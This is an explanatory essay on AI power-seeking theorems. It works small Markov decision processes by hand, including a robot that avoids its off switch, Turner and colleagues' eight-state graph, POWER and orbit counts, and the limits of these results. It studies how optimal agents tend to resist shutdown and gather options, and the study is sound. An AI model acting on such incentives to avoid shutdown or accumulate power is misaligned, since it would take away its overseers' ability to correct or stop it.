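# Small Markov decision processes as illustrations of power-seeking and incentive theorems

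## What is a small Markov decision process, and how can one accompany a theorem?

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which it makes the next. MDPs are the standard way to describe tasks in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Since about 2016, some AI safety researchers have also used MDPs and similar models to prove theorems about what a very capable agent would do under many different goals. According to several of these theorems, most goals reward an agent for keeping its options open, avoiding shutdown or influencing its own feedback. The proofs usually appear alongside a tiny environment, such as a graph of a few states or a small grid. Some of these environments add evidence, while others only illustrate the theorem, and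 telling which requires a little basic MDP theory.

### A robot with an off switch

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and action) and a reward, here a number for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call this an idealised form of the learning problem, which allows precise theoretical statements.

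A simple example is a robot with three states: hall, kitchen and off. In the hall it can stay, walk to the kitchen or press its own off switch. In the kitchen it can stay or walk back to the hall. Once off, it stays off. Researchers call a state that leads only to itself a terminal state, and they often represent shutdown this way. Every action works as intended, so all the transition probabilities are 0 or 1.

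A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The robot has three choices in the hall, two in the kitchen and none when off, which makes six policies. To compare them we need the value of a state under a policy, which is the sum of all the rewards the robot collects from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V = R(now) + γ·R(next step) + γ²·R(the step after) + …

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has value 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The best achievable value of a state, V*, satisfies a recursion called Bellman's equation. For the robot, V* is the reward of the present state plus γ times the highest V* among the states the robot can reach in one step.

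Now take two goals. The *kitchen reward* gives 1 for each step in the kitchen and 0 otherwise. The *off reward* is the same except that it gives 2 for each step spent off. At γ = 0.9 the recursion produces these results:

| State | Kitchen reward | V* and best move | Off reward | V* and best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 9, walk to the kitchen | 0 | 18, press the switch |
| Kitchen | 1 | 10, stay | 1 | 17.2, walk to the hall |
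| Off | 0 | 0, none | 2 | 20, none |

Under the kitchen reward, walking back to the hall from the kitchen is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, which is less than the 10 for staying. Under the off reward, which differs in only one number, staying in the kitchen is still worth 10, but the robot does better to leave and be switched off. It gives up one step's reward in the hall and then collects 2 for ever, which is worth 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 20 = 17.2.

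The robot's choice also depends on the discount rate γ. Under the off reward, a robot that starts in the kitchen heads for the switch only if γ is above 1/2. Below that, the reward it would lose during the step in the hall outweighs the later gain, so it stays in the kitchen. A higher γ therefore does not always make the robot more likely to avoid shutdown.

The kitchen reward contains no penalty for being off. The robot avoids the switch only because an off robot never gets back to the kitchen. Sutton and Barto use a small example in which the designers add the aversion to shutdown by hand. A can-collecting robot has a battery that is either high or low, and if it searches for cans on a low battery it may run flat, shut down and wait for rescue, for which the designers set a reward of −3. People find the theorems interesting because the aversion emerges from goals that have nothing to do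 with shutdown. Some common goals, though, favor ending early. Sutton and Barto mention the usual reward for escaping a maze, −1 for every step until the robot is out, and an agent with that reward does best to finish as soon as it can.

### Optimal policies and trained policies

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in expected total reward. With six policies, anyone can find an optimal one by listing and comparing them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind much of the later work, relies on the standard result that every reward function on a finite MDP has at least one optimal policy.

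The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a method called dynamic programming can compute an optimal policy if the transitions and rewards are known and there are few enough states and actions to list in a table. Usually the transitions are unknown or there are far too many states, so a learning algorithm has to build a policy from experience. A trained policy is whatever policy that algorithm has produced when training stops.

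The two can differ even in the robot's house. A robot with the off reward might start in the kitchen and learn by trial and error, collecting 1 at every step. If it never presses the switch during training, it never receives the reward of 2, and its trained policy may well be to stay in the kitchen forever. That policy has a value of 10, when 17.2 was available. More exploration or another algorithm might have led the robot to the switch.

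Theorems are easier to prove about optimal policies than about trained ones, because an optimal policy depends only on the MDP's states, transitions, rewards and discount rate. If the names of two states are swapped, the optimal policies swap in the same way, so arguments from symmetry apply directly. A trained policy also depends on the learning algorithm, the starting parameters, the order of the experiences and when training stopped, and a theorem would need an assumption about each. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite MDPs, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in high-dimensional environments. They expect the key conclusions to generalise anyway, but they do not prove this.

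### The claim the theorems try to make exact

The idea predates the mathematics. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example is a chess robot. As he later put it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try not to be turned off. The kitchen robot example adds numbers to the same argument. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) extends the argument from survival to resources. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will try to get them.

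Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so, he concluded, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the thesis, points out that this sentence contains two claims with an inference between them. One is about goals: certain means would help to achieve many of them. The other is about agents: many of them will in fact pursue those means. The step from the first claim to the second is where the difference between optimal and trained policies comes in. Even for an optimal policy the step needs care, since an agent may care about several things at once. (Thorstad's example is that money would serve many of his goals, and he still would not rob a bank.)

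*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) was an early attempt to turn the idea into mathematics. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent gathers and spends resources in each of them to reach the final state it values most. The main theorem concerns a region the agent does not care about. If the agent can take resources from that region without a lasting loss, and can use them to reach a better outcome elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy takes some action in that region instead of leaving it alone.

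They illustrate this with a toy model called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to flip a bit somewhere else. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, not counting the bits in one region. Suppose it finishes with two unburned bits in that region and a 0 somewhere else. It could have burned one of the two and used the energy to turn the 0 into a 1, so its strategy was not optimal. Provided the other regions started with enough 0s, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the region that doesn't count, or all but one.

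Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing, and that a model of a perfect maximiser is not suited to working out when a limited agent would start to behave like this. They also define resources as things that unlock actions, so it is not very surprising that the agent collects them. Turner and colleagues later removed this limitation by starting from bare states and transitions.

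### Counting goals, or fixing one

Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on Turner's model. These theorems hold the environment fixed and vary the goal. For the robot, this means counting the reward functions that make it optimal to end up off. Three different rewards can be assigned to hall, kitchen and off in six ways. If γ is close enough to 1, the robot settles in whichever state has the highest reward. That is the off state in two of the six cases, and the other four make it optimal to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues call such a set of permuted reward functions an orbit. Alongside this count they use POWER, which measures how well placed an agent is in a given state, on average over many goals.

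Incentive theorems hold one objective or learning algorithm fixed and describe which parts of the environment it rewards the agent for influencing. Suppose the robot has the kitchen reward, and a person with a remote control switches it off with probability 1/10 at each step it spends in the kitchen. The value of the kitchen drops from 10 to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. A robot that could disable the remote would gain about 4.7, so it has what this literature calls an instrumental control incentive over the remote. With the off reward, disabling the remote would be a loss, because the person's button is a shortcut to the state worth 20. Researchers in this area often draw the problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which quantities affect which, and read the incentives off the arrows.

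A theorem that counts goals leaves open whether the goals people actually give to machines resemble the typical goal counted. An incentive theorem avoids this problem because it specifies an objective, but it applies only to that objective.

### Three ways to put an environment beside a proof

Whichever family a theorem belongs to, its author can work through the accompanying environment on paper, solve it by computer, or train an agent in it. In each case, it helps to ask whether the proof already guarantees the result.

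A hand-worked example that meets the theorem's assumptions could not have come out differently. The Bit Universe behaves as it does because of how it was defined. Such an example is still useful because it shows that the assumptions can all hold at once and lets a reader check whether the formal definitions match the intuition they are supposed to capture. Small MDPs are most useful for testing claims that nobody has proved, since a single one can refute a claim about "every optimal policy", though no number of them can prove it.

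A solved environment is one for which a computer has found the optimal policies exactly. The usual choice is a gridworld, a small MDP whose states are positions on a grid. In the version that Sutton and Barto made standard, which an online demonstration called *Gridworld* reproduces, the grid is five squares by five and the agent moves north, south, east or west. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Two special squares give rewards of 10 and 5 and move the agent to another part of the grid. This grid has 4²⁵ policies, about a million billion, which is too many to list. The program instead starts from a guess at the value of every square, applies the Bellman recursion to all the squares repeatedly until the values stop changing, and then picks the best move in each square.

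That calculation can contradict a theorem whose assumptions the grid satisfies only if there is a bug or a mistake in the proof. But these theorems are mostly inequalities, so they don't determine how large the difference is. For the three-state robot, Turner and colleagues' shutdown result implies that at least as many of the reshuffled goals favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up off. The count was four to two, but a tie would also have satisfied the theorem. In a larger environment, computing the count may be the only way to learn how lopsided it is. A researcher can also solve a grid that breaks one of the assumptions, with a low discount rate or with moves that sometimes fail, to see whether the conclusion still holds there, which the proof does not settle.

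A theorem about optimal policies does not constrain what an agent does after a million steps of training, so the theorem is still true if the agent switches itself off. Training the agent tests whether this algorithm, in this environment, gets close enough to optimal for the theorem to be a useful guide. Some incentive theorems are about the learning algorithm, often about its behaviour in the limit of unlimited training, and then the run tests only whether finite training resembles that limit. In both cases the result depends on choices that are not part of the proof, such as how much the agent explores. Under the off reward, for example, pressing the switch is optimal for the robot, and a theorem that counts goals would include this reward among those that favour shutdown, but a robot that never found its switch during training stays in the kitchen.

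## How does one small example carry the proof that optimal policies keep options open?

Turner and colleagues published their proof at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, and they use one graph of eight states to explain nearly all of it. From the start state an agent can go left, go right or enter a terminal state, which can stand for shutdown. In plainer labels than the paper's, the possible moves are:

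| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | Left gate, Right gate, Terminal |
| Left gate | L1, L2 |
| L1 | L1, L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| Right gate | R1, R2 |
| R1 | R1, R2 |
| R2 | R1, R2 |
| Terminal | Terminal |

Every move succeeds, and none leads back to the start. The two sides are identical except for one arrow, which lets an agent at R2 stay there. An agent at L2 has to go back to L1.

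The states have no rewards yet. Turner and colleagues call this a rewardless MDP, and they leave the rewards out to study what happens as the rewards vary. They claim that going right is optimal for more reward functions than going left. This seems true because the agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, and one thing more. It still needs a proof, because infinitely many reward functions favour each side. For example, a reward of 1 at L1 and 0 everywhere else favours left. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a blog post about an earlier stage of the work, describes how a sceptic could answer every example of convergence with a reward function that goes the other way, and conclude that the whole idea is subjective. Much of the formal apparatus exists to answer this objection.

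### Options as visit distributions

To compare the two sides, we need an exact definition of "option". Turner and colleagues use the state visit distribution, which lists how often the agent visits each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted by γ. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stays at L1 forever has 10 discounted visits to L1 and none to any other state. If it alternates between L1 and L2, starting at L1, it has about 5.26 discounted visits to L1 and 4.74 to L2. The discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 10, because the agent is in some state at every step.

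The value of a policy is then the sum of each state's reward times its discounted visits. So the set of visit distributions available from a state contains everything about the environment that matters for an agent there, whatever its goal. The terminal state has one available distribution, L1 has two (staying or alternating), and R1 has three (staying at R1, alternating between R1 and R2, or moving to R2 and staying there).

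Some of these visit distributions are never the single best choice under any reward function. Alternating between R1 and R2 is an example. If one state has a higher reward, the agent does better to stay there, moving first if necessary, and if the rewards are equal, alternating only ties. Turner and colleagues call such a distribution dominated. A visit distribution is *non-dominated* if at least one reward function, at some discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, makes it strictly better than every alternative. On the left, alternating is non-dominated. With a reward of 1 at L2 and 0 at L1, an agent at L1 can do no better than go back and forth, because it can't stay at L2.

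### Working out POWER

Turner and colleagues take "power" to mean the ability to achieve a range of goals, which they attribute to one prominent account in philosophy. In an MDP, that suggests averaging a state's optimal value V* over many goals. They make two repairs to that average. They subtract the reward of the present state, since the agent is already there and has no control over it. They also rescale, because the raw value usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is

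POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Now suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. One such reward is 1/2 on average, and the larger of two is 2/3 on average.

At the terminal state the agent collects the same reward r at every step, so V* is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of the terminal state is 1/2 at every discount rate.

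At R1, the agent can collect the larger of the R1 and R2 rewards at every step from the next one onwards. After subtraction and rescaling, only that larger reward remains, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3, again at every discount rate.

L1 is more awkward. If L1 has the higher reward, the agent stays. If L2 does, the agent gets it only on every other step and has to accept L1's reward in between. Both cases fit into one expression:

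(larger of the two rewards + γ × reward of L1)/(1 + γ).

The POWER of L1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.59, between the terminal state's 0.5 and R1's 0.67. As γ falls towards 0, the POWER of L1 rises to 2/3 and the gap to R1 closes, because an agent that cares only about the next step can choose between two states from either L1 or R1, so the missing arrow doesn't affect it. The gap is widest as γ approaches 1, where the POWER of L1 falls to 7/12.

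The same graph shows why Turner and colleagues did not use an older measure called empowerment. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about the state n steps later. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in by then. That number is two from both L1 and R1 for every n, so empowerment is equal at the two states, although an agent at R1 clearly has more control over what happens. Turner and colleagues give other small graphs where empowerment fails to measure control, including one where its value keeps changing depending on whether n is even or odd.

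These figures still depend on the choice of uniform random rewards. If the only possible goal gives 1 at the terminal state and 0 elsewhere, the terminal state has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0. A sceptic can therefore object to the choice of distribution over goals, just as they could object to the choice of a single goal.

### Swapping the rewards

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with the other members of its orbit, the set of versions made by reshuffling its rewards among the states. The reward function in the three-state robot example had an orbit of six members, and one that gives eight states eight different rewards has 40,320. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, because its states can be shuffled in the same way.

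Turner and colleagues describe the comparison within an orbit as a vote. Each member of the orbit votes for right if right is strictly better, votes for left if left is strictly better, and otherwise abstains. An inequality holds for "most" reward functions if the favoured side gets at least as many votes as the other in *every* orbit. This definition uses no distribution over goals, so the sceptic can pick any starting reward function and the favoured side must still get at least as many votes in its orbit.

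The proof doesn't need to check all 40,320 reward permutations one by one, because a single swap is enough. The swap exchanges the rewards of the two gates, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2, and leaves those of the start and terminal states unchanged. Suppose some reward function R makes left strictly better than right, and call the swapped version R′.

- Every plan on the left has a twin on the right that visits the matching states at the same times. So whatever the agent could earn on the left under R, it can earn on the right under R′.
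- The same holds in the other direction for the swapped rewards. Whatever the agent can earn on the left under R′, it could already earn on the right under R.
- By assumption, under R the best plan on the right earns strictly less than the best plan on the left.

Putting these together gives a chain:

Left(R′) ≤ Right(R) < Left(R) ≤ Right(R′).

Under R′, right is strictly better than left. The swap doesn't change the terminal state's reward, so if left also beat shutdown under R, right beats shutdown under R′. Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each reward function that makes left optimal is therefore paired with its own reward function in the same orbit that makes right optimal, so right is optimal for at least as many reward functions in the orbit as left.

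The pairing doesn't always work in reverse. Suppose L2 and R1 each have a reward of 1 and all other states have 0. Going right is better, because the agent can stay at R1 forever but can visit L2 only every other step. After the swap, the rewards are at R2 and L1. The agent can stay at either one, so left and right tie. The original rewards favor right, but the swapped ones don't favor left, because of the extra arrow at R2.

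If a single state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has eight members. Three of them favour left (those with the reward at the left gate, L1 or L2), three favour right, and the two with the reward at the start or the terminal state favour neither. The definition of "most" allows this tie. If two states have a reward of 1, the orbit has 28 members, and at γ = 0.9, 10 favour right, 8 favour left and 10 favour neither. So "most reward functions" can mean a tie in one orbit and a modest lead in another, and an overwhelming majority has to be shown separately.

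*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* explains the turn to symmetry. Directly calculating the share of reward functions for which one set of choices beats another means solving a system of inequalities that the post calls "generally a huge mess", even in tiny environments. Earlier theorems avoided this by assuming that rewards are independent and identically distributed across states and that the agent does not discount the future. The published version needs neither assumption for the result about left and right. In the special case of independent and identically distributed rewards, shuffling the states leaves their distribution unchanged, so the orbit has one member and the result reduces to right being at least as likely to be optimal as left.

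### The propositions behind the picture

Turner and colleagues' general results follow the example closely. One set of visit distributions "contains a copy" of another if a swap of states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. The proof applies the swap twice, so repeating it must undo it, as with the swap above.

Suppose the visit distributions available from state s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from state s′. By Proposition 6.6, s then has at least as much POWER as s′ for every discount rate γ from 0 to 1 and for most distributions over bounded rewards. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the same statement with s and s′ swapped is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. In the example, s is R1, s′ is L1, and the extra option is to move to R2 and stay there.

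The result compares two states at a time. By the same proposition, in every orbit at least as many reward distributions rank L1 above the terminal state as below it, and at least as many rank R1 above L1 as below it. It doesn't follow that most reward distributions rank the three states in the order terminal, L1, R1 from lowest to highest, because the members of the orbit that agree with one comparison need not be the ones that agree with the other. The paper notes this limit in a footnote.

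Proposition 6.9 is about actions. Take an action a in state s whose visit distributions contain a copy of those that follow another action a′. The proposition has two conclusions, each with its own condition:

1. If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a leads on average to at least as much POWER as a′, for most reward distributions.
2. If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an equivalent one) at s, then a is optimal at least as often as a′, for most reward distributions.

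Both hold at every discount rate. The graph meets both conditions when a is going right and a′ is going left, since the agent never returns to the start and each side has only one entrance. The single entrance matters because, if a third route also ran through the left side, swapping the rewards would change that route's value. The argument that the swap turns reward functions favoring left into ones favoring right would then fail.

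A copy has to match step for step, and this is a severe demand. Compare going right with shutting down. An agent that shuts down is in its final state from the next step onwards. An agent that goes right must pass through the gate first, so no plan on the right is an exact copy of shutting down, and Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply. The gap is real. Give six states a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0. At any discount rate below 1, the resulting orbit has seven members for which shutting down is optimal and going right is not, and only six for which the reverse is true. In most of those seven the gate is one of the states with no reward, so the agent that goes right loses a step. Shutdown does win this one vote against the right-hand branch alone. (Against both branches together it loses, by 7 to 2.)

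### Where a far-sighted agent ends up

That one lost step matters only because the agent discounts future reward. Turner and colleagues' other main results remove its effect by letting γ go to 1, so that only the agent's long-run average reward per step matters, not the reward it collects on the way. These theorems replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which record the fraction of time the agent spends in each state in the long run.

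From the start, the agent can divide its time in the long run in six ways: all at L1, half at L1 and half at L2, all at R1, all at R2, half at R1 and half at R2, or all in the terminal state. The gates no longer appear because the agent can't stay in them. The even split between R1 and R2 is dominated, for the same reason as before.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes, D and D′. If D contains a copy of D′, and no outcome in either set shares a state with a non-dominated outcome outside both, then for most reward distributions an outcome in D is at least as likely to be optimal as one in D′. The second condition ensures that swapping D′ with its copy does not change the remaining outcomes. If D also contains a non-dominated outcome outside the copy, the reverse statement is false.

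On the graph, let D be the long-run outcomes on the right and D′ be shutdown alone. Swapping R1 with the terminal state produces the copy of D′ inside D. The outcomes on the left share no states with either set, so both conditions hold. In the orbit with six 1s and two 0s, the count that was 7 to 6 in favour of shutdown is now 7 to 1 against it. The one remaining case in favour of shutdown is where R1 and R2 are the two states with no reward.

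Corollary 6.14 requires even weaker conditions. If there are at least two states in which the agent can end up and stay, then for most reward distributions, ending up outside any given one of them is at least as likely to be optimal as staying in it. If there are at least three such states, the reverse is false. The proof swaps the rewards of two states. If a reward function makes the terminal state the best place to end up, swapping the terminal state's reward with R1's makes R1 the best place instead. Here D is everything except the given state, so nothing is left that could violate the second condition.

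In this graph, a simple count gives a stronger bound than the corollary. An agent can stay forever in four states: L1, R1, R2 and the terminal state. If all the rewards are different, each of these states has the highest reward of the four in exactly a quarter of the orbit. Shutdown is therefore optimal in at most a quarter of the orbit, whereas the corollary guarantees only that it isn't optimal in more than half. According to the blog post, such guarantees can be stronger when a symmetry repeats, and if it occurs twice over, the agent is at least twice as likely to take the convergent action.

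### From endings to shutdown

The corollary applies to any state where an agent can stay, and most such states have nothing to do with shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. A robot that maximises its average reward tends not to idle on that exact spot for ever, but it may well cross it on the way somewhere else, and the corollary does not imply that it will avoid doing so.

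Shutdown is different because nothing leads out of it, so an agent that enters it also ends up there. If most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere, they also make it optimal never to enter shutdown. This step is the whole shutdown argument, and it depends on modelling being switched off as a single terminal state. If operators routinely switched a robot back on, its off state would not be terminal, and the argument would give no more reason to avoid it than to avoid the centre of the room.

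The blog post quotes a stronger version from an early draft of the paper, in which preventing shutdown is optimal for most far-sighted agents that would otherwise be shut down, however complicated the prevention is. This holds because the theorem concerns average reward, and a thousand steps spent on prevention don't change the long-run average. An agent that discounts future reward even slightly would have to weigh those steps.

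Theorem 6.13 also doesn't cover the path the agent takes. In the graph, an agent whose favourite state is R2 gets the same average reward whether it goes there straight from the gate or passes through R1 first. Turner and colleagues warn that one can't infer an agent's actions from where it ends up, and in an appendix they construct an environment where moving to the state with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

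Turner and colleagues do offer one situation where the inference works, which is a fork where two actions lead to sets of long-run outcomes that have nothing in common, and one set contains a copy of the other. The action leading to the larger set then tends to be optimal and also tends to seek POWER. They suggest that such forks are fairly common where some actions are irreversible. Their earlier Proposition 5.5 helps explain why irreversibility matters so much. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER can differ by at most 1 − γ times the range of the rewards. This bound approaches zero as the agent becomes more far-sighted, so if every move can be undone at once, all states have nearly the same POWER. Shutdown is the extreme opposite case, and a robot that could break a vase is a milder one. Turner and colleagues use Proposition 6.9 to argue that an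 optimal policy tends not to break the vase straight away, since doing so would strictly reduce the available options.

### Pac-Man without a score

One illustration in the paper is a frame from Pac-Man, where the player moves through a maze while ghosts chase it. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final screen. In the other directions, it can reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Turner and colleagues keep the game's rules but ignore its score, so that every screen can have any reward. They conclude that, as the rewards vary, going right tends to be optimal over going left for an agent that maximises its average reward.

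The figure is an example worked by hand. No agent plays the game, and the paper doesn't report solving it. The result follows from Corollary 6.14 if the screen on the left is terminal and the player can end up in other places without passing through it, and anyone who has played Pac-Man can confirm both. The figure checks that the conditions hold in an environment nobody designed for the theorem, which is useful because Proposition 6.9's conditions are so hard to satisfy. It also shows that the result doesn't depend on the game's own incentives. Players normally avoid ghosts because dying ends the scoring, but most of the reward functions in the count are nothing like the score.

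The example shows only that an optimal player tends not to die here and now, since that would commit it to one final screen out of thousands. It does not show that most reward functions favour staying alive indefinitely. The ghosts keep moving, so presumably most of the screens on which the game can stand still for ever are "game over" screens reached by dying somewhere else, and the corollary counts those among the alternatives to dying here. A player whose favourite final screen is one of them would avoid this ghost and then seek out another. A conclusion about death in general would require using Theorem 6.13 to compare all the ways of dying with all the ways of surviving, and the outcome would depend on how many of each there are.

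The result for the eight-state graph also depends on how the designer draws the states. Shutdown is optimal for relatively few reward functions there because it is one state and the alternatives are several. If the designer drew a separate terminal state for each way the agent could be switched off, such as one for every room the robot might be in, shutdown would be optimal for a larger share of reward functions. The theorem would still be true of the new graph, but it could support a weaker conclusion about shutdown.

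### What Turner and colleagues hold back from claiming

The authors are fairly open about the gap between their theorems and real systems. In an appendix, they show how much their idea of power depends on optimality. They note that there is a policy under which the reader chooses a winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery.

Another small graph has a very large number of actions. From the start, half the actions lead to a state on the left and half to a state on the right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, nearly every action leads to the same final state, but one action leads to a second and another to a third. An agent that can find the optimal policy for any goal has more POWER on the right, where it can choose among three final states instead of two. An agent that learns the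 environment by trying actions at random will almost never find the two actions that lead to the second and third states, so the left is better for it.

Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. With uniform random rewards and average reward, an agent that still acts at random at the start has a POWER of 1/2. Once it has found the three final states that are easy to reach, it has 3/4, and if it knew all five it would have 5/6. Under this definition, an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving. But the theorems about most reward functions use the original version. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later took another approach, looking for a property called retargetability that many decision procedures share whether or not they are optimal.

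The theorems also assume that the agent sees the complete state, but most real tasks are only partially observable. They allow randomness, but the copy has to be exact, so two regions that look alike may not match if moves fail with irregular probabilities in different places. In the eight-state graph, even a small chance of failed moves on one side could invalidate the swap. The paper expresses the hope that future work will cover sets of outcomes that are "almost similar". POWER changes smoothly with the discount rate, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. The paper has no matching result for which actions are *optimal* near 1, and the orbit in which shutdown beat the right-hand branch by 7 to 6 at every rate below 1 shows that one can't simply assume it.

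The count weights every member of an orbit equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be much more likely than others to be specified. People who build AI systems usually try to specify a good reward function rather than picking one at random. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to specify the members of the orbit that do not reward harmful power-seeking. That is a reasonable worry, but it is a guess about designers that the theorem neither supports nor undermines.

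Turner and colleagues go beyond the graph to conjecture that, at discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorems assume an environment with a single agent, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else. They also say their results do not mathematically prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

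## When does a small example disprove a claim?

Turner and colleagues' theorems deal with how much POWER a state has and how many goals make an action optimal. In the eight-state graph these two quantities agree, since going right leads to more POWER and is optimal for more goals. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues use a single small graph to show that the two do not always agree, so optimal agents do not seek power more or less by definition. That one graph is enough to disprove the claim that the quantities always agree, which thousands of agreeing graphs would not prove.

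### A detour that gains power

From the start, the agent can go north or north-east. The following five-state graph reproduces all their numbers:

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | North, North-east |
| North | North, North-east |
| North-east | A, B |
| A | A |
| B | B |

An agent at North can stay there forever or move on and end up at A or B, while an agent at North-east can only end up at A or B. Suppose again that the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let γ approach 1. The POWER of North is then 3/4, the average of the largest of three rewards, and the POWER of North-east is 2/3, the average of the largest of two. So the agent seeks more POWER by going north.

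Yet going north is optimal for only a third of the goals. Suppose A has the highest reward of the three places to stay. An agent that goes north still has to pass through North-east to reach A, so it arrives one step late and loses about the difference between A's reward and North's. It does better to go north-east at once. The same is true if B has the highest reward. Going north is optimal only when North itself is the best place to stay, which happens with probability 1/3.

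The two measures differ because POWER depends on how much the agent gains under each goal, while the count depends only on which action is better. When North is the best place to stay, an agent that can stay there collects on average 1/4 more reward per step than one that can only stay at A or B. Averaged over all goals, this is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, the gap between 3/4 and 2/3. Under the other goals, going north causes a one-time loss of less than one step's reward. This loss vanishes from POWER when averaged over an endless future, but it still makes north the wrong choice. Turner and colleagues describe this as the difference between a mean and a "median".

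The result also holds away from the limit. At any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the POWER of North in this graph is 2/3 + γ²/12, and the share of goals that favour going north is 1/2 − γ/6. At γ = 0.9, North has a POWER of about 0.73 against 0.67, and 35% of goals favour it.

The same graph also refutes the weaker claim that an action which seeks more POWER under *most* reward distributions is optimal under most of them. An agent at North can reach every long-run outcome available from North-east and one more, so North has at least as much POWER under most distributions. If going north also tended to be optimal, at least as many distributions in every orbit would favor north as favor north-east. But the uniform distribution is the only member of its orbit, and under it north is optimal with probability 1/3, against 2/3 for north-east.

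None of this contradicts the theorems. Theorem 6.13 correctly implies that at least as many goals favour ending up at A or B as favour staying at North. We can safely infer actions from POWER only at forks whose branches lead to separate outcomes, and here both moves can lead to A and B.

### Control that empowerment misses

Small graphs also show that POWER differs from empowerment, the older measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry about its state n steps later. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after n steps. Its definition has no discount rate, so whoever computes it has to choose n.

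The empowerment of a state can depend heavily on n, the number of steps considered. In one small example, a hall has two side rooms. An agent in the hall must step into one of the rooms, and an agent in a room must step back. An agent that starts in the hall could be in either room after an odd number of steps, so the hall's empowerment is one bit. After an even number it is certainly back in the hall, so the empowerment is zero. The hall's empowerment therefore does not converge as n grows, as in Turner and colleagues' example. With uniform random rewards, its POWER does converge, to 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

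In a second pair of graphs, empowerment is equal at every horizon although the agent has more control in one graph than in the other. In the simplest such pair, the agent chooses between two middle states and then moves to one of two final states. In one graph, each middle state leads only to its own final state. In the other, the agent can reach either final state from either middle state. In both graphs, the agent can reach two states after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is one bit at both horizons.

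If the left middle state and the right final state each have a reward of 1, an agent that can choose freely at both stages collects both rewards, while an agent in the other graph has to give one up. POWER is therefore higher at the start of the graph with free choice, at about 0.67 compared with 0.62 at the start of the other, when rewards are uniformly distributed and γ = 1/2.

These examples refute a less exact claim than the one about detours. Nobody had stated a theorem that empowerment equals control, so the graphs only show that a formula doesn't match an intuition, and a defender could change the formula. Turner and colleagues themselves suggest measuring information about the whole path instead of the state at step n. In the two-stage graphs, that would give one bit and two bits, which is the right order.

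### How many ways are there to end up?

The most persistent objection to the counting theorems is about how the graph is drawn. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner replies to people who told him that the results rest on arbitrary modelling decisions. In his example graph, the agent can go down to a single final state, or go right, where it can reach any of three final states. For γ near 1, going right is optimal for three quarters of the goals.

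The objector then asks why the final state below should count as one state. It could be a million different states that happen to look alike to us. Working through some redescriptions with independent uniform rewards shows how much depends on the answer:

| How the modeller describes the final states | Share of goals that favour going right |
|---|---|
| One below, three on the right | 3/4 |
| The three on the right merged into one | 1/2 |
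| The one below split into three, and the agent picks which | 1/2 |
| The one below split into a million, and the agent picks which | about 3 in a million |
| The one below split into a million, and chance picks which | about 7/8 |

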